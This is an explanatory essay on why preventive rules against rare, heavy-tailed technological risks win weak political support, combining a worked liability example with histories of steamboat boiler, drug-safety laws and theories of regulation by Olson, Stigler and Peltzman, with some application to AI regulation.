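# Why rules to prevent rare technological disasters win weak political support

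## The claim and a worked example

A preventive rule is a legal duty to reduce a risk before harm occurs. Examples include building codes that require smoke alarms and laws that require companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Disaster relief, compensation and prosecution come after the harm. *Mapping AI Policy*, a survey of options for legislators who want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), puts the choice between preventing harms and responding to them first among its seven design factors.

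Certain technological risks seem to attract fewer preventive rules than their size would justify. One explanation runs as a chain:

1. The risk is technical, diffuse, privately borne and heavy-tailed (the terms are explained below).
2. Public support for prevention is therefore weak, or wide but of little weight when people vote.
3. The firms that would pay for prevention are few and organised.
4. Those firms block the rule or dilute it.

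Any link in the argument can fail. The risk may fall on one town or one trade, so the people at risk know who they are. Voters may care a lot, especially just after an accident. The firms may disagree, or want the rule because it will hurt smaller rivals, and even an organised industry sometimes loses. A preventive rule that passes in time is therefore evidence against the claim only if all the earlier links held.

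Parts of the chain come from different disciplines. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay on how US agencies handle extreme risks, lists three explanations for the neglect of these risks. Psychologists say people tend to ignore small probabilities. Economists say prevention is a public good, so everyone hopes someone else will pay for it. Political scientists say voters do not reward spending today to prevent a disaster half a century away. Phillips-Robins thinks all three probably have some merit. The last two links in the chain add industry opposition, which none of these explanations depends on.

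### The terms

A technical risk is one that the people exposed to it cannot judge for themselves. A homeowner can see a loose stair but not a fault in the wiring behind the wall.

A diffuse risk spreads its expected loss over so many people that each has little reason to act. An example is a contaminant in a city's tap water that slightly raises every resident's chance of falling ill. A privately borne risk falls on individuals and firms separately. They absorb, insure or settle their own losses, so the public doesn't see the combined loss. When household pipes burst, for instance, each household calls a plumber and perhaps an insurer, and newspapers don't report the total.

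In a heavy-tailed risk, a few very rare, very large events make up most of the expected loss. An everyday example is a river that leaves some cellars damp in most years and floods the town once in a lifetime. Phillips-Robins contrasts human height, where extremes hardly matter, with share prices. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 index between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%, while the expected maximum under a bell curve with the same average and spread would have been near 16%.

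A risk can have some of these properties without the others. The harm from road crashes is spread across many people and borne mostly by private individuals, but crashes kill at a fairly steady rate, and a ministry can publish the count every year.

Salience is how much attention voters give an issue and how much it affects their vote. Approval is what they tell pollsters they favour. Suppose that 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favour a safety rule, but only one supporter in a thousand would switch candidates over it. The rule has 80% approval, but the issue would shift only 80 votes. A legislator who defies strong approval on an issue of low salience therefore risks very little, whereas one who passes a rule that most people dislike may lose the seat. Low salience and low approval call for different remedies, since persuading people who already agree achieves nothing. *extinction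 risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a recent example. It reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, while the protesters it describes are angry about water and power bills, noise and spoiled landscapes. One polling figure in an advocate's essay is thin evidence, and it cannot show how many of the 89% would vote on the issue.

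### One risk in numbers

Suppose a country of 100 million households faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $100bn. The expected loss, or the average over a very large number of such years, is $1bn a year, which is $10 per household. If the damage were spread evenly, each household would lose $1,000 in the year of the accident. More likely, the accident would ruin a million households, costing each $100,000, and spare the rest. A household that cannot tell in advance which group it will be in then has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $100,000, so its expected loss is still $10. A cautious family would pay somewhat more than that to remove the risk, but would be unlikely to give up an evening to do so.

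Five firms each cause a fifth of the risk. A rule would remove all of it at a cost of $60m a year to each firm, or $300m in total. Spending $300m to save $1bn is well worth it. Even if the firms passed on the whole cost through higher prices, the average household would pay $3 and be $7 better off overall.

The firm has a 0.2% chance each year of causing the accident, so it imposes $200m of expected harm on others. But it has only $10bn to lose. The accident would bankrupt it and leave the victims with the other $90bn of damage. The firm's own expected loss is therefore 0.2% of $10bn, or $20m. It opposes the rule because complying would cost it $60m and save it only $20m.

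Even the $20m may be too high, because courts might not trace the accident to the firm or take everything it owns. Where losses are small and spread across many people, many victims would never sue.

Blocking the rule is worth $40m a year to each firm. A $20m lobbying campaign pays for itself in six months, even if one of the five firms pays for it alone. The households together stand to lose much more, but each has at most $10 a year at stake, and one household's letter or donation will barely change the outcome. The economist Mancur Olson based a general theory of organised groups on this asymmetry, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson used it to classify regulatory politics.

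If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, a four-year term has a 96% chance (0.99⁴) of passing without one, even without the rule. In 96 terms out of 100, then, a politician who blocked the rule would have the same accident-free record as one who passed it. In the other four, the rule would prevent a catastrophe, but voters would see only an ordinary term. Even over two terms, the chance of no accident without the rule is 92%.

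Firms often find it easier to weaken a rule than to defeat it. Suppose they offer to accept a version that costs each of them $10m and removes a fifth of the risk. Each firm's net loss shrinks from $40m to $6m. The public's net gain is $150m a year instead of $700m, and the politician can announce a law. Most voters can't tell the two versions apart, because the risk is technical and neither version has visible results.

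### The judgment-proof problem

The example depends on the gap between $20m and $200m. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it could pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because it loses $30,000 either way.

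In the formal model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h is the harm. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)h, which means spending on care until the last dollar removes one dollar of expected harm. A judgment-proof firm, whose assets y are smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead if it cares only about average gains and losses. It stops spending earlier, when the last dollar removes h/y dollars of expected harm. In the worked example h/y is ten, so a dollar of care must remove at least ten dollars of expected harm to be worthwhile to the firm. The rule removes $200m of expected harm for $60m, or a little over three dollars per dollar spent, so the firm finds it far too expensive.

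According to Shavell, such a firm takes too little care and also enters dangerous businesses that it should have stayed out of. He gives the example of an electricity company with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars in damage. The problem is milder where courts hold a firm liable only for negligence, because a firm that takes proper care is then not liable at all. But the firm in the worked example would still take too little care, because proper care costs $60m and the bill it avoids is $20m.

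The economic case for a preventive rule is that a duty to take precautions before operating does not depend on what the firm can pay later. Shavell adds two qualifications that opponents of regulation can fairly cite. The rule is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise it, and a firm that complies still does not pay for the harm it continues to cause, so too many firms may enter the business.

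Texas provides evidence that the effect occurs in practice. In 2001 the state began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Using state records, Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms that had better records. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, small drillers' violations of water protection rules dropped after the law while large drillers' did not change, as would be expected if small firms had been counting on bankruptcy.

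Newer research on the same industry fits less neatly. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Low-value wells tend to pass to smaller companies, and idle wells that changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later. Large firms may be passing clean-up costs to buyers who will never pay them. But small firms also keep old wells producing for longer, which is a legitimate reason to buy them.

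The problem extends to richer firms as the worst case grows. A firm in the example with $30bn at stake would be indifferent to the rule, and a richer one would favour it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that companies training the most capable AI models cannot be rich enough to cover the worst case. He gives two disasters for comparison, Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125bn, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16tn. A company worth $1tn would bear a sixteenth of the pandemic's cost. He adds that these companies are racing one another, so each fears falling behind if it alone pays for safety. Kolt (2024) similarly argues that organisations building AI systems have limited reason to install adequate safeguards, because they do not bear the harm they spread across society.

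### When the opponents are right

The example has so far assumed that the rule removes the whole risk, which real rules seldom do. The rule costs $300m in total and the expected loss is $1bn, so it breaks even if it removes 30% of the risk. If it removes less, it costs more than it saves, and the firms that oppose it are right, whatever their motives. But they would oppose it whether it removed 10% of the risk or all of it, so their opposition isn't evidence for or against the rule.

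Compulsory insurance changes the firm's incentive. If each firm must insure the full $100bn, a fair premium is $200m a year, and a rule that removes the risk saves the firm the whole premium. The firm now gains $140m a year from a rule it used to oppose. Its break-even point is now 30%, the same as society's, so its opposition becomes evidence that a rule isn't worth its cost to society.

| Case (yearly figures for one firm) | Cost to the firm | Firm's own saving | Saving to society | Firm's interest | Worth its cost? |
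|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule removes all the risk | $60m | $20m | $200m | Oppose | Yes |
| Rule removes a fifth of the risk | $60m | $4m | $40m | Oppose | No |
| Diluted rule removes a fifth | $10m | $4m | $40m | Oppose mildly | Yes |
| Full insurance, rule removes all the risk | $60m | $200m | $200m | Support | Yes |
| Full insurance, rule removes a fifth | $60m | $40m | $40m | Oppose | No |

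Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the same point with smaller sums. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm faces an expected liability of $1,000. If required to buy $500,000 of cover, the same person pays a $5,000 premium. The incentive to take care then depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions. If it cannot, the premium stays at $200m whether or not the firm spends its $60m, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care.

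### What experience teaches under a heavy tail

The example had one accident of one size, but real accidents vary in size. When the distribution of losses has a heavy tail, ordinary accidents are a poor guide to the average loss. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of events with losses above x falls as a power of x. With an exponent of 1.2 and a minimum loss of 1, in any unit, that share is x to the power −1.2. Newman derives the formulas for the figures below in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (his exponents are higher by one, so 1.2 here is 2.2 there). The mean loss is 1.2 divided by 0.2, or 6, but the median, the loss that half of all events exceed, is only about 1.8. About 88% of events fall below the mean, and the worst 1% account for about 46% of total damage.

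Someone who has lived through five such events has a 54% chance of never having seen one as large as the average. That person may reason sensibly from experience and still estimate the danger at a third of its true size. More data improve the estimate only slowly. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same point about the power laws behind the "80/20" rule. Under some of them, 92% of observations fall below the true mean, so a reliable sample average requires far more data than anyone usually has.

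Nuclear accidents are a real example of such a tail. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents since 1946 and estimates the cost of each in dollars. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 makes up nearly 60% of the total cost. Among accidents that cost more than $20m, the median loss fell from $283m before 1980 to $77m afterwards, and accidents also became rarer. Someone who looked only at ordinary accidents would have concluded that the industry was getting safer, but the tail grew so heavy that the fitted curve has no finite mean. The fit rests on just 59 events after 1980, and better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the fall in the median, but no plausible correction would remove Fukushima from the total.

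Specialists can misjudge such a tail as badly as the public. Nuclear engineers estimate risk by listing the ways a plant might fail and assigning each a probability and a cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared these estimates with actual losses and found that they understated the frequency of accidents costing over $1bn by a factor of about a hundred. According to Wheatley and colleagues, defenders of the method reply that most such analyses cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. That is a fair defence of the engineers, but a legislator who takes the published number for the whole risk will still underestimate the frequency of these accidents by the same factor.

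The worked example assumed a 1% yearly probability of an accident, and the rule pays for itself if the true probability is above 0.3%. The chance of fifty years without an accident is 61% if the yearly probability is 1% and 86% if it is 0.3%. Fifty accident-free years would therefore do little to settle whether the rule is worth its cost, and a new technology doesn't have a record that long.

*AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by computer scientists, had argued that estimates of AI catastrophe are too uncertain to justify restrictions. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact odds, and that where a catastrophe is a serious possibility, they should choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Phillips-Robins rejects that rule because either option can lead to catastrophe. Research on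 dangerous pathogens, for example, might start a pandemic or stop one. He thinks officials should estimate the probabilities anyway, however roughly, because a decision to do nothing also depends on a guess about them.

But Phillips-Robins distrusts the arithmetic in extreme cases. If the accident would cost $100tn instead of $100bn, the rule would pay for itself at a yearly probability of 0.0003%, a figure nobody could confirm or refute. In such cases he asks for a plausible argument in words alongside the calculation.

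## Safety laws that followed deaths, 1838 to 1962

Congress has passed preventive rules for technical risks, but often only after people had died. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Carpenter and Sin note that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event arouses the public, and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. Scholars treat it as the main alternative to the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries shape rules to serve themselves. If the narrative is right, deaths would raise a risk's salience for long enough to outweigh the industry's better organisation. The histories of steamboat boilers, a poisonous medicine sold in 1937 and the sedative thalidomide support parts of the narrative and contradict others.

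### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon established the idea in political science with *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure groups. A law becomes possible when the three meet, usually briefly, in what he called a policy window. Someone, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, has to bring them together. An accident can open the window, but Kingdon thought it usually did so only if it confirmed a worry people already had or followed similar accidents.

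Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compares hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gave a stricter definition of a focusing event. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm, or suggest that worse is coming, to a particular place or group. The public and officials must learn of it at almost the same time, so nobody can shape the news before it spreads. Birkland found that an event's effect depended on who was ready to use it. A community of engineers and scientists pressed for better precautions after each earthquake, while hurricanes had no comparable lobby.

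Together, the two accounts suggest that an event leads to a law when its victims are visible, people can identify its cause, and a bill is ready to pass.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran on high-pressure boilers, which sometimes burst. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Boats kept their fires burning during stops so that they could leave quickly, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the shaft did. As the water level fell, the fire heated the uncovered metal until it weakened. Crews knew that low water was dangerous, but they did not know why.

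*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces the political response. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people. A bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers reached the House but did not pass. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several western states copied it. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state.

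In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60. This time Congress ordered an investigation, and the Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836 a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache experimented on boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It also disproved a theory that water entering a hot, nearly dry boiler flashed into steam and burst it, and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

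An 1832 bill that came close to the right remedy would have paid for federal inspections and outlawed building up steam at a stop without enough water in the boiler, but it failed. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student's history of the episode, steamboat owners opposed regulation and experts disagreed about what caused the explosions. The most serious obstacle was doubt about whether Congress had the constitutional power to interfere with private property.

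President Van Buren wanted a law, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838. That April the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and the House acted. The resulting Act was the first federal safety regulation, but it was weak. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year but had no standard to apply. Their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also relied on liability, treating an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because the typical owner had too little money to be worth suing.

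The second law came in August 1852, after another run of disasters. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the preceding eight months. The yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers imply only about 240 deaths for all of 1852, so the higher count must include other waters or other kinds of accident, or be wrong.

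The new Act created a federal inspection service. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which makes a weak boiler fail without a steam explosion. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Under the Act, a passenger steamboat could not get its papers until it complied.

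In 1852, shipowners on the east coast tended to oppose the bill, but western owners wanted a new system, partly because the government would pay for the inspections. Owners also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing removed each owner's temptation to undercut the others by hiring unqualified men. Congress strengthened the preventive rules but, at the owners' request, weakened liability by dropping the clause that made an explosion evidence of negligence.

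Safety improved greatly over these years. The table averages the yearly rates for the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before the first Act took effect | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the first Act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second Act | 2 | 28 |

The death rate fell by about 69% from each period to the next, but the two laws were not equally effective. After allowing for the long downward trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, Langlois and colleagues found an effect of the 1852 Act but none of the 1838 Act. If the earlier trend had continued, explosions between 1853 and 1860 would have been about 2.7 times as frequent as they were.

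Even that estimate may overstate the law's effect, because glass water gauges, stronger boiler heads and a pump that kept working at the dock all came into wide use shortly before 1852. River men also knew little of the Franklin Institute's findings until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. But the researchers found no comparable break when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the turning point, which suggests that the law was responsible for part of the change.

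In his 1966 history, the standard account, John Burke describes an unregulated system that failed until public outcry and scientific knowledge forced Congress to act. The figures support only part of this account. Boilers were becoming safer per mile travelled long before any effective law, and Langlois and colleagues put the danger in the same order of magnitude as that of car travel for most of the twentieth century. They quote an earlier historian, Louis Hunter, who thought that legislators responded less to total losses than to the shock of particular disasters close to home. If he was right, focusing events determined when these laws passed, whether or not the risk was growing. Even so, an effective inspection system was not in place until 28 years after the *Aetna* explosion.

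### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed the government to seize adulterated or falsely labelled medicines and prosecute the sellers, but it did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, had a small group draft a replacement, and Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor from New York, introduced it that June. The bill covered cosmetics and advertising as well as labels, and gave the government new powers to set standards for food.

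*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, describes the next five years as a campaign of attrition. Makers of packaged medicines wanted to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. Apple growers objected to binding limits on the lead and arsenic that sprays left on fruit. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep that job. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict seizures. The next year the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA control over advertising that affected health.

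Most of the opposing companies were small or medium-sized, unlike the handful of large firms in the worked example. Cavers thought they were strong because each member of the House had some affected business in the district. The companies did not expect to kill the bill, and its backers seldom doubted that some law would pass. Cavers believed the opponents aimed to narrow the law while convincing the public that it was adequate. The public heard little about this fight. In five years the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

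In the autumn of 1937, a medicine killed about a hundred people. Ballentine (1981) recounts the case in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. Sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for infections, sold as tablets and powder. A salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid, and the company's chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for safety, and in September the firm began shipping it as Elixir Sulfanilamide.

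On 11 October 1937 the American Medical Association received reports of deaths in Tulsa, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracing bottles of the elixir, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons made. One inspector found a bottle on a patient's grave. Cavers estimated between 73 and somewhat over 90 deaths. Later counts are higher, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 71 adults and 34 children.

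The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds for the recall.

President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938. The FDA credits public outcry with reshaping it and driving it through Congress, but Cavers gives several reasons to doubt that outcry had so much effect. He suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew the law existed, and five months after it passed, consumer organisations were still writing to ask what had become of the bill. Opponents also kept winning concessions. In March 1938, with the deaths still recent, Congress left the regulation of advertising to the FTC. In June the apple growers got a clause through the House that made it easier to challenge FDA regulations in court,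 although negotiators from the two chambers later softened it.

The elixir deaths led Congress to adopt a preventive rule for new medicines. None of the earlier versions of the bill would have required a company to show that a medicine was safe before selling it, and Cavers conceded that the disaster might have happened even if one of them had been law. The drafters had decided in 1933 that the FDA should continue to police offences after they occurred, and Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have been politically impractical. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them safe. The Senate passed it without debate, and a fuller version from the House went into the final Act.

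Cavers was confident that some law would have passed without the deaths, but he admitted that he was a biased judge, and his claim cannot be checked. The bill had been stuck in the House since March 1937 and had run out of time in two earlier Congresses. The deaths may have kept it from running out of time again, but his account shows that they did not end the opposition.

The FDA had also acted as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, making the case for a stronger law before the elixir deaths. A federal law barred it from spending money to lobby Congress, so from 1933 it exhibited dangerous and fraudulent products that it could not act against under the 1906 Act. A columnist named the display the "Chamber of Horrors". After the deaths, the agency's head, Walter Campbell, presented them as the latest example of a problem he had been describing for years. Carpenter's later book on the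 FDA documents how agency officials used such opportunities to extend their influence, according to Reason Foundation's review, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Many pregnant women took the drug, a German sedative, for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA. The clause added after the elixir deaths let her refuse a drug on safety grounds. But the 1938 Act also allowed a drug onto the market automatically if the agency didn't object in time, so she had to keep sending the application back for more data. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

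The drug harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), and 17 in the United States. The American cases occurred because the company had already sent doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients took them.

Americans were meanwhile worried about the cost of medicines. The FTC had investigated antibiotic prices in 1958 (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*), and in 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry, which started with high prices and the length of patents (FDA, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*). By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum. In July he alerted the press to thalidomide, the drug Kelsey had kept off the American market, and the story revived the bill. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October.

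Kefauver already had a bill ready, and the disaster helped to pass its provisions on drug testing, but the final law left out those on patents and prices. Its best-known provision requires companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and the existing safety rule had already kept the drug off the American market. The law also tightened control over drug trials, which more closely addressed what had gone wrong.

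Voters seldom see the harm that prevention has spared them, but in Germany they could see what Frances Kelsey had prevented in the United States by refusing to approve thalidomide. The harm was easy to recognise, it fell on children, and doctors could trace it to one drug, so American politicians could act on it even though it had happened almost entirely abroad.

Some critics argue that crises expand regulators' powers and that the powers then remain. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, says the FDA used crises in 1901, 1937 and 1960 to change from an agency that ensured buyers had accurate information into one that decides which drugs they may have. The sequence is broadly right, whether or not the result was good. A disaster can show that a risk is real without showing how strict a rule would be worth its cost, and a legislature acting soon afterwards is poorly placed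 to judge that.

### Disasters that produced no law

These three histories start with a law and trace back to the deaths that preceded it, which makes disasters seem more likely to produce laws than they are. Suppose that five of 50 disasters lead to a law. Someone who studies only the five laws will find a disaster before each one and may conclude that disasters produce laws, although 45 of them did not. Correcting this selection problem requires looking for the disasters that produced no law.

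While the food and drug bill was stalled, for example, a slimming drug called dinitrophenol blinded some of its users and killed others. Ballentine quotes Campbell saying in 1937 that the drug had been on the market for some years and that the deaths and blindness were continuing. The bill was before Congress for most of that time, and the FDA was campaigning for it, but the 1906 Act did not change.

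The most likely reason is that dinitrophenol injured people one at a time, in different places, over several years. Each family had a private misfortune and perhaps a doctor who suspected the cause. The elixir killed about a hundred people within weeks, and every bottle came from one company. The same bill was pending in both cases, so having a bill ready was not enough. A risk that people bear privately can therefore do a great deal of damage without ever producing a focusing event.

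*Steam Boilers in Cities*, a nineteenth-century editorial in Scientific American, described a boiler explosion that had caused many deaths in the magazine's own city two years earlier. The authorities had done nothing to prevent another, and hundreds of similar boilers stood in cellars under workshops. The victims were visible and the cause was obvious, but Congress's authority over steamboats came from its power to regulate commerce between states, which did not obviously extend to a boiler in a cellar. A city rule would have imposed costs on nearly every local business that used steam, and the city seems to have had no equivalent of the Franklin Institute study or the Senate bill of 1838 to adopt.

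The *Sultana* is harder to classify. This steamboat exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865, and Design World puts the death toll at between 1,500 and more than 1,800, at least ten times that of the *Moselle*. The first notable response came from a private company, founded in Hartford the following year, that insured boilers and inspected the ones it covered. Congress later passed another steamboat safety act, whose text The Huntingdon Journal, a Pennsylvania newspaper, printed in May 1871. The *Sultana* may have contributed to it, but six years is a long time for a policy window to stay open. The explosion came at the end of the Civil War, within two weeks of President Lincoln's assassination, when the country's attention was elsewhere. Steamboats also already had a federal inspection service, so the remedy that had seemed obvious in 1852, creating such a service, could not be proposed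 again.

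## Theories of who wins in regulation, and the US chemicals law

The slimming drug dinitrophenol and the boilers in city cellars show that a harm can continue for years without leading to a law. Theories of regulation try to explain this by asking who would pay for a rule and who would gain from it. Mancur Olson, George Stigler, Sam Peltzman and James Q. Wilson developed the best-known ones between 1965 and 1980. In the same years, Congress passed costly preventive rules that, according to the earlier theories, it had little reason to pass.

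### Olson on large and small groups

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) starts with a group member deciding whether to pay for an effort that would benefit the whole group. If the effort costs C, the group would gain V in total, and the member would receive a fraction F of that gain, the member will pay for the effort alone only if F × V is greater than C.

The collective action problem is that the members of a large group may all want a campaign to succeed, yet each does best by leaving it to the others. Suppose a $1m campaign would win cleaner air worth $100m. Four resort owners sharing the gain equally would get $25m each, so any one of them would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. Ten million residents would get only $10 each, so none of them would pay $1m. Small donations don't solve the problem, because at the same rate a $20 gift buys $2,000 worth of cleaner air,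 of which the donor receives a fiftieth of a cent.

Olson concluded that large groups organise only if they can force members to pay, as governments do with taxes, or can offer something that only members receive, such as insurance or a magazine. Small groups with large stakes can organise without either, but they may still do less than would be best for them because each member would rather another member paid.

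The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described this pattern before Olson explained it. In a study of tariffs quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, he thought the interests for and against a tariff were in theory about equal, but its opponents put almost no pressure on Congress. Political economists later applied Olson's reasoning to pollution, as Melnick recounts in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998). Each person has a small stake in clean air, while the few companies that would pay for it are already fairly well organised. If this reasoning is right, lawmakers would consistently neglect clean air.

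### Stigler on what industries want from government

Olson explained which groups organise, and Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, examined what they obtain by organising. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

He listed four things an industry may want: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because a subsidy draws in new firms that take a share of it. The oil industry had instead obtained import quotas. These cost the public at least $5bn a year, although $2.5bn in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

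Voters would reject such a scheme in a direct and informed vote, but they seldom get one. They choose representatives who decide hundreds of questions, so learning about any single question takes more effort than it is worth to them. They usually don't notice a policy that hurts each of them slightly, but the industry does, and it can offer a political party votes and money. A politician who refused favours to ten industries would face ten organised enemies and could expect little gratitude from everyone else.

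Some of the evidence is good, such as the record of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated flights between states and had not let any new major airline start since 1938. Susan Dudley adds in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) that these flights cost much more per mile than flights within one state, which the board did not control.

Stigler's own statistical tests gave mixed results. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tried to predict when states would begin to license 11 occupations, from barbers to vets. Only nine of the 22 estimated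 effects were statistically significant, though all nine were in the expected direction, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

For preventive rules, the larger problem is Stigler's choice of cases. He studied truck weight limits, which truckers' rivals wanted, and occupational licensing, which members of an occupation often want because it keeps others out. He knew that some regulation hurts the industry it covers, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He called such rules exceptional and said his theory could explain them too, but he did not test it on a safety rule that the industry had fought. An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article.

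Stigler is now associated with regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an older version of the theory in a 1955 book, which Melnick summarises. Bernstein thought most regulatory laws came from short bursts of public anger. The new agency starts out crusading, but public attention fades, and officials who deal with the same firms every day come to want good relations with them. In Bernstein's version, the industry loses the fight over the law and wins later, whereas in Stigler's it usually wanted the law from the start. Both versions remain in use. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler and Olson to argue that the largest technology companies are likely to shape AI laws in their favour.

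### Peltzman on why industry does not take everything

Peltzman, also at Chicago, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and reached a different conclusion. In Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), a politician tries to win the largest possible majority:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who benefit from a policy. The probability that a beneficiary supports the politician is f, and the probability that anyone else opposes the politician is h. A larger transfer to the beneficiaries raises f, but it also raises h because it costs the losers more. The politician increases the transfer until the next dollar would lose as many votes as it gains. As a result, even an industry that receives all the benefits of regulation gets less than a perfectly run private cartel would give it.

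Peltzman modelled prices and entry, but his reasoning also applies to safety. Suppose a legislator can choose among ten levels of strictness. The first level wins 10,000 votes from the public and loses 1,000 that the industry could have delivered. Each further level wins 1,000 fewer than the one before and loses 1,000 more. The fifth level wins 6,000 and loses 5,000, but the sixth wins 5,000 and loses 6,000, so the legislator stops at five. If the issue is half as salient, so that each level wins half as many votes but loses the same number, the legislator stops at three.

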